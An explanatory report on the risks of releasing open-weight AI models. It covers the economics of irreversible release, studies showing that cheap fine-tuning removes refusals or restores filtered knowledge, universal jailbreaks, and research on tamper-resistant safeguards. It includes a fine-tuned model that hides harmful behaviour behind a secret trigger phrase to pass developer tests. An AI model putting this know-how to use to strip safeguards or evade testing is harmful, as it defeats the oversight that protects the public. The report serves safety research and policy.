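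New training methods can also improve models that have already been released. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had published about a thousand worked examples that could teach an existing model to reason at length before answering, so nobody testing Llama in July could have used them.

When a new method appears, any developer can repeat its tests, but if the results are bad, the developer of a closed model can restrict it, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict weights it has already published. Publishing therefore makes possible everything people later learn to do with the weights, including things that no test on the day of release could show. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every action before release more important.

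### The economics of irreversible choice

Economists worked out the logic of irreversible decisions in the 1970s, while thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. A government that leaves a forest standing can still build the road later, but it can't get the old forest back once the road is built.

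The usual method at the time was to estimate the average benefit of each option and choose the higher one. Henry showed that this method leads people to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because it ignores the chance to learn something before deciding.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a form that fits model weights well. Let P be the eventual value of publishing a model and W the value of withholding it. Both depend on how dangerous the model is, which the developer doesn't yet know. E stands for the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability. A developer that must decide today can do no better than the larger of two averages, max(E[P], E[W]). A developer that can find out first will choose the better option in each case, and on average gets E[max(P,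 W)]. The value of learning before deciding is the difference:

E[max(P, W)] − max(E[P], E[W])

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible decision, such as publishing weights. This value can't be negative, because a developer that learns more can keep the option that looks better today if it really is better and switch if it isn't.

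Fisher stresses that waiting has this kind of value only if the decision maker learns something useful from it and is still free to choose afterwards. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also makes clear that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it can't resolve the ignorance. A three-month delay therefore has no value of this kind if nobody tests the model, and neither does a review that the developer has promised to ignore.

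The result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have found exceptions where people can commit gradually. A developer can gradually widen access to a hosted model, but going from a hosted model to a public download is close to all or nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model with an 8% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. A review reduces the result by 1, which includes the price of the tests and the benefits lost during the delay. If the review finds danger, the developer withholds the model and gets 0. The numbers are invented, and the units could be anything.

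| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | | 0 |
| Publish now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.2 |
| Perfect review, then publish if safe | 0.92 × 10 − 1 | 8.2 |
| Review that catches half of dangerous models | 0.92 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 − 1 | 4.2 |
| Publish now, if recall could cap the loss at 5 | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 | 8.8 |

The perfect review is worth almost seven times as much as publishing now, and even the mediocre review is worth more than three times as much. A simple cost-benefit test would still approve publishing now, because its expected value is positive.

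The last row shows how much this depends on irreversibility. If the developer could recall a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 5, publishing at once would be better than even a perfect review, because the developer could learn from the release with little loss. A company with a hosted model is in roughly this position, which helps explain why OpenAI could recover from a mistake with GPT-4o.

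Takedowns and successor models reduce some of the loss from publishing a dangerous model. But publishing at once is better than the perfect review only if that loss is below 12.5, so these remedies would have to prevent at least seven-eighths of the harm. There is no evidence in the record of mirrors and derivatives that they could.

Real reviews also raise false alarms. Let c be the catch rate, the share of dangerous models that the review stops, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of safe models that it stops by mistake. The review then has an expected value of 9.2(1 − f) − 8(1 − c) − 1. This is more than the 1.2 from publishing at once when

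8c > 1 + 9.2f

A review that catches half of dangerous models is worth having if it stops fewer than about a third of safe ones. If it stops no safe models, it needs to catch only one dangerous model in eight. A review that stops models at random is never worth having, however strict it is, because it stops the same share of dangerous and safe models.

Models can become more capable after release, which lowers the catch rate of a review done beforehand. Suppose 5 of the 8 percentage points of danger come from models that are dangerous on the day of release, and the other 3 from models that become dangerous as tools improve. A review that finds every danger present at release then has a catch rate of 62.5%, and its value falls from 8.2 to 5.2. The review is still well worth doing, but passing it is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it appears to be.

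Economists sometimes confuse the value of learning with the net value of waiting, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. In the example, learning whether the model is dangerous is worth 8, the difference between 9.2 and 1.2. Subtracting the cost of the review leaves 7, the net value of waiting. A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs this net value.

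The conclusion depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. At 1%, publishing at once and the perfect review both have an expected value of 8.9, and below 1% publishing at once is better. This is a good reason not to put every small open model through an expensive review. Above about 9%, publishing without a review has a negative expected value.

Nobody knows the true figures for a frontier model, and disagreement about them may matter more than the value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. Similarly, someone who puts the harm from a dangerous release at 10 instead of 100 will disagree with the example because they value the outcomes differently.

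### The lasting costs of withholding

Delaying a release also does some harm. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research, and Tse and colleagues add that defenders responding to a cyberattack can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems. If the model is released three months late, a hospital attacked in the second month gets no help from it, and that loss can't be reversed either.

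The OECD discusses a similar problem in climate policy. A government that waits for better science may avoid spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming while it waits. Both the spending and the warming are irreversible, so the case for delay depends on their relative size.

The same is true of weights, and the worked example can include the losses from testing and delay. A perfect review remains better than publishing at once until those losses total 8, most of the 10 that a safe release is worth. A review that catches half of dangerous models loses its advantage at 4. The losses can easily get that large if models age quickly. If waiting halves the benefit of a safe release, from 10 to 5, the perfect review is still worth 3.6, but the one that catches half is worth −0.4, which is worse than either publishing at once or never publishing.

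The objection is strong against slow, inaccurate reviews but much weaker against short ones, because a developer that waits a month keeps almost all of its options. The developer can also give some people access in the meantime. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company released a hosted version, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

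Withholding a model is harder to defend if the review raised a false alarm, since the public may never get the model's benefits. But the developer can test a withheld model again, while a later test cannot help if publishing was the mistake, because the weights cannot be recalled.

### Theft, hardware and age

Withheld weights may still be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on security. A thief would get a more capable model than most open-weight models and could remove its safeguards. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, although the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after a limited release.

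But the risk of theft is mainly an argument for better security, because the chance of theft would have to be very high to make review pointless. If thieves took a quarter of the dangerous models that developers withhold, and each theft did as much harm as publication, the perfect review would still be worth 6.2. It would beat publishing immediately as long as the chance of theft was below 87.5%. Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because a government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, while publication gives the model to everyone.

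Hardware is a more serious limit for the largest models. Tse and colleagues accept that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among people with money and expertise, but they explain that it can spread because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which others need only download and run. Users also don't have to own a server. AISI calculated the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens at the developers' own prices. It came to about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host can monitor and refuse such use, but someone who rents processors and loads the weights faces much less scrutiny.

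The need for hardware therefore limits how much an attacker can do at once. Running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing power, but asking one copy for advice on a weapon takes very little. Hardware also gets cheaper, and the weights will still be available when it does.

A published model may also become less dangerous with age. A leading model can be ordinary within a year, and defenders can prepare for an ability before it becomes public. AISI points out that if open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, companies with access to the closed models have that long to find and fix weaknesses that hackers could exploit. An old model is less useful to an attacker once companies have fixed those weaknesses.

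This works better for some harms than others. Software companies can send out a repair in days, though many customers take much longer to install it. No comparable repair exists for the human body's vulnerability to a new virus, and old instructions for producing one stay accurate when better chatbots appear. Even where age helps, some of the damage happens before it does. If a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over five years and defenders neutralised it after one, the loss in the example would fall from 100 to 20. That is still above 12.5, so the perfect review would remain the better choice.

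### When an equivalent model is already public

The argument for waiting is much weaker if people can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, because withholding a second one would prevent little of the harm. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.

In the example, an equivalent public model could cap the added loss at 5, just as a successful recall would. If the benefit of a safe release stayed at 10, publishing at once would be worth 8.8 and the perfect review 8.2. But people who can already download a similar model gain less from another one. If the benefit shrank to 2, publishing at once would be worth 1.44 and the review 0.84. The review loses in both cases because it lowers the value by 1 and can prevent an expected loss of only 0.4, though much less is at stake in the second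 case.

The claim that an ability is already public holds only if an equivalent open-weight model has been released. A similar score on a general test isn't enough to show equivalence, and a closed model with the same skill doesn't count, because its host can still switch it off. A developer whose model is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, as Moonshot's was in November 2026, has no equivalent to point to. Later developers will cite its release as evidence that the ability is already public.

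## How does fine-tuning after release add to the risk?

Someone who downloads a model can change it as well as run it. Fine-tuning can make a published model more dangerous by weakening its refusals, adding or restoring harmful knowledge, or improving skills such as using software tools over a long task. Weakening refusals takes few resources because the model already has the ability and only its behaviour has to change. Adding knowledge or skill takes data, expertise and computing power because the model has to be taught something.

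### Weakening refusals

A model gets most of its knowledge from its original training text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning on a small number of examples can be enough to make the model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an early experiment on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They fine-tuned the models on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the most harmful grade, before and after fine-tuning.

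| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on the same number took only five adjustments to its weights. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples to train a model to behave safely.

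The Alpaca and Dolly results show that people can weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. A company that customises a chatbot for schools could make it less safe without noticing. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

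Those models are now old, but refusals are still easy to remove. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that less than $200 of fine-tuning on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%. It adds that researchers have removed refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When the article appeared, nobody had publicly shown whether the same was possible with Kimi K3.

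The article also describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use the internet. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The testers made each request once and did not try to get past refusals. Overall, the models refused outright 57% of the time, but two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

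Two models are too few to show what is typical. 10a Labs cites a larger 2025 study in which Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 modified models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some attempts to remove refusals evidently work better than others. The process can also make a model perform worse, according to the West Point article.

### Restoring missing knowledge

Developers sometimes try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with viruses when it trained Evo 2. Anyone who wants to restore that knowledge through fine-tuning then has to train the model on the missing material.

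In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that the institute had excluded from its training data, and some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities improved. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because they had no version of Evo 2 trained on those genomes from the start to compare against.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this problem by training models both with and without viral proteins. They used ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences, and the two largest were also clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers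 then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, and checked when each one matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

The smallest models caught up almost immediately. The most expensive recovery, for a three-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The experiment measured how well models predict viral proteins, an ability that is only one part of what someone would need to make a dangerous virus.

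Restoring knowledge to a small language model can be just as cheap. Maiwald and colleagues describe an earlier study in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Undoing the effect of the filtering took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which would cost about $50 in processor time.

The price is therefore similar to that of removing refusals, but the data are much harder to assemble. Ten or a hundred examples can weaken refusals, whereas 305 million tokens is about two thousand books of text. Maiwald and colleagues warn that suitable data may not exist for every subject, and that some people who want it would not know how to fine-tune a language model. Their experiment was easier because the missing protein sequences came from a public database.

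Larger models also cost more to retrain. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many parameters per token as O'Brien's model, so the same amount of fine-tuning would cost roughly $750 for the arithmetic alone. The real cost would probably be much higher, because the processors would have to hold all 2.8 trillion weights and because larger models needed more training to recover in the protein experiment. A company or a government could still afford it.

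### Improving skills

Some dangerous activities depend more on persistence than on facts. To break into a computer network, for example, a model has to plan, run programs, notice what went wrong and try something else. Developers usually teach such skills through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires many tasks with reliable checks, and enough computing power for the model to attempt them many times.

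Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what this kind of training can add to a model that is already strong. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, across hundreds of fields. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. Another company could have attempted something similar once K3's weights were public, and Cursor had already built a coding model on Kimi K2.5. But few people who want to misuse a model have the money and staff for such training.

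Attackers may benefit from other people's work, because a model's hacking skill can improve along with its ordinary programming skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material and tasks in its broader training data, which it removed for the public release. On Moonshot's internal test of turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

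Someone who fine-tuned the released model on similar data might regain those 9.5 percentage points, a small gain compared with the 81% that anyone gets by downloading the model. OpenAI found a similar limit when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model improved, especially in biology, but on average remained below OpenAI's closed o3.

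### Modified models on public platforms

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one, because they can download somebody else's. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few very popular models raised the average. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for every audience.

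The 3,471 modified models in the later study by 10a Labs show similar growth. From January 2024 until November 2025, people published about 89 a month. Then a free tool that automated the work appeared, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. OpenAI's gpt-oss attracted particular attention, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of versions of it with the safeguards removed.

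10a Labs also looked for software that uses such models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI model classified 37% of the projects as general chatbots and 25% as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. Nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The projects averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that most had few users.

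The modified models were also mostly small. About 41% had between three and eight billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer, and were far weaker than frontier models. The counts show that models willing to help with almost anything are easy to find, but they don't measure how much harm people have done with them.

### Fine-tuning sold by closed developers

A closed developer that sells fine-tuning takes some of the same risk, as the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on its own computers, and the customer uses it through the developer's service. The developer can therefore screen the examples, test the trained model and cancel the customer's access.

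In 2023, the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues. The researchers' GPT-4 grader identified all 100 as harmful, so better screening was possible. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and these passed every check they tried. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on those ten, 87.3% of its answers to the test requests received the highest harmfulness grade.

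A developer can also add safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. When the researchers added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. The developer can test the finished model too, but a customer can try to hide the change. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model gave the most harmful grade of answer to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase.

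Each of these controls can fail, but the developer of a closed model has several chances to catch a problem. If a fine-tuned model passes the tests and then behaves badly, the developer can still see the requests and shut the model down. Nobody can do this with a model that someone fine-tuned on their own hardware.

A closed developer can also stop selling fine-tuning. In May 2026 OpenAI restricted access to its self-service fine-tuning, and active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a discussion on the company's forum. In another discussion, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer says that the service offered only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, which were well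 behind OpenAI's best models by then.

Closed models can also misbehave without fine-tuning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both had this problem. The research group FAR.AI discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks for them, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Google and xAI can block these prompts once they know about them.

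### Does fine-tuning make every open release dangerous?

Casper and colleagues argue that, with enough fine-tuning and data, people can undo the safeguards in any model. How dangerous this is depends on the model's capabilities, because removing refusals only makes a model comply with harmful requests, and a weak model may not be able to help much with them.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness and ability in one measure:

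effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Researchers used accuracy and compliance rate to compare models before and after removing their refusals. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that a model answers correctly, and the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it agrees to answer. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The difference between the results before and after, which they call the safety gap, grew with the size of the model.

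Removing refusals adds more risk when the model is more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 90%. For a weak model that is accurate 30% of the time when it complies, the chance of a correct answer to a harmful request rises from 3% to 27%, an increase of 24 percentage points. For a strong model with 80% accuracy, the chance rises from 8% to 72%, an increase of 64 points.

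The measure also makes weak models look more dangerous than they are. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If only accuracy above 25% counted, the weak model's gap would be 0.04 and the strong model's 0.44. A multiple-choice test is a rough guide to real danger, but Gemma 3 270M would be of little use in planning a cyberattack even if it never refused.

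Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals adds no risk if the model didn't refuse in the first place. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Similarly, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was held back by its limited ability, which further training could improve.

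A developer deciding whether to publish a frontier model should therefore give the model's refusals almost no weight. It should assume that someone will soon share a version that complies with nearly every request, and that later training will make some versions more capable than the one it tested. These assumptions usually matter little to the decision to release a small open model.

The exceptions are harms that require little ability, so a model far too weak to help design a virus may still be good enough to contribute to them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The West Point article argues that a chatbot could help radicalise someone by encouraging them over a long conversation, even if it could give no useful information about weapons.

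## Can safeguards be made to survive modification of the weights?

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because the weights still contain the knowledge the model was trained to withhold. A more durable safeguard has to change what the model knows or make the weights harder to retrain. Researchers have tried three approaches: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training a finished model to resist later changes, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete before publishing the rest.

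Researchers judge each approach by its tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard by changing the weights. Nobody expects an unbreakable safeguard, so they report how much training text, how much money or how many fine-tuning steps it takes to remove one (a step is one adjustment to the weights).

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One version saw all the data, and the others saw data without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages:

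1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of documents contained few or none of these terms and passed straight through.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the other 8% and separated dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main phase of training they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught. One version used the classifier in a short final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

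They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, which did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

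The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The best defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same training taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

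Dangerous passages often appear inside harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents either removes harmless text or leaves dangerous text in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

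But Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, a much stronger model. The reason is hard to establish because developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to large-scale filtering.

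### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Someone could therefore supply the missing knowledge by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine, without changing any weights.

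O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search engine can find the information, because a person could find it without the model. That is true of a single fact in a single paper, but less convincing for a task that requires finding, comparing and interpreting dozens of papers, where a capable model saves the most work. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

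Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from making good use of the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.

### Training a model to resist change

Filtering requires a developer to train the model from the beginning on different data. It would be much cheaper to take a finished model and make it hard to retrain. The best-known proposal is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It rehearses the attack during training:

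1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how much harmful behaviour the copy has regained.
3. Training adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while trying to preserve ordinary abilities.
4. The process repeats with other simulated attacks.

The paper applied TAR to weapons knowledge and to refusals, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand the paper's own attacks. But two outside groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable in general, so O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

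Other defences had the same trouble. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often reported that it resisted training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers ran tests, the best defence lasted only several hundred training steps. This is probably because developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and real attackers can choose a different one. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that people could undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples.

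Later results have been no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, against nine kinds of modification, and every model failed against at least one attack. The study searched for the most effective settings for each attack, as a determined attacker would. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is not very dangerous.

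TAR reduced the worst result slightly, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% on the general test with TAR and about 45% without it. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None of the defences resisted all the attacks while preserving general ability.

The defences did better in one easier test, where the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of the data harmful examples, and tuned two defences against it. In some cases harmful answers fell sharply. Resistant training may therefore be useful to a company that wants to customise a model without accidentally weakening its refusals, but it doesn't stop someone trying to remove them.

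### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on correct labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative, developed in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as covering that subject updates only the reserved weights. The model trains on some ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

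This method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved weights, which already specialise in it. In one experiment, the researchers taught a small model English and Spanish and then removed its Spanish. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the rest of the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

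Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology in several ways, and measured how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (further training of a finished model to suppress a subject) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
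| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the reserved weights was therefore as durable as strict filtering, and the model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method slowed general learning by about 6%.

Experiments have produced different estimates of how much more durable filtering is than unlearning. In this experiment, undoing filtering took about seven times as much text as undoing unlearning. Rathi and Radford found that it took 13 times as much for their token filter, but only 1.5 times as much for an ordinary document filter. Because the advantage may be small, a developer that relies on filtering would need to test its own filter.

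Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. The method, called GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. Training then always updates the module, but updates the general weights only some of the time. Most of the knowledge that is specific to virology therefore builds up in the module. The output of each layer is

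C(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + …

where x is the input, C is the general part, each M is a module, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On a hosted service, setting m to 0 is enough. In an open-weight release the developer must leave the module's weights out of the file, because otherwise any user could set m back to 1.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed about as much ability as filtering the training data did, with little effect on the model's other abilities. GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when the researchers hid half of the labels. On the subjects they were meant to lack, models trained on filtered data were then as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training,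 while GRAM was as good as one 60% of the way through.

The approach also worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of the deleted ability than smaller ones did, measured against ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

Modules would give developers more choice about releases. A developer that filters its training data must decide before training what to remove, and may discover only at the end that the filter failed. With modules, it could test the finished model before deciding which modules to delete. It could then publish the reduced version and offer the full one to vetted laboratories as a hosted service. A single training run with four modules would allow 16 versions of the model.

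Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this research in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, and added that testing should settle whether the risk can be reduced. So far there is much less evidence that GRAM is durable than that filtering is. The attackers had only about 0.5 million tokens for each subject, roughly one six-hundredth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with them. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in its Claude models and may never do so.

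Another method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Many of the largest open-weight models have this design. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to move hazardous knowledge into a few chosen experts, which the developer can then remove. Hazardous text updates only the chosen experts, and ordinary text trains the others while the chosen ones are blocked. The parts of the model that all tokens pass through stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge already stored there would remain after the chosen experts are removed.

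### Which harms can these methods reduce?

Filtering and removable modules suit harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Making a biological weapon requires precise facts that relatively few documents contain, whereas a model can be abusive without any rare knowledge. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary models.

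Even in biology, filtering has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on whole scientific fields than on narrow topics, so a developer may have to remove material that vaccine researchers need. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering out medical content also slightly reduced the models' scores in biology.

Offensive hacking is much harder to separate from useful skill. Programmers looking for flaws to repair do much of the same work as criminals looking for flaws to exploit. A developer could remove a model's programming ability altogether, but that would remove one of the main reasons people use the model. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

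The cybersecurity module in GRAM doesn't show that hacking ability can be cleanly separated from general knowledge. The researchers trained it on academic papers about security and measured how well it predicted similar papers, but didn't test whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

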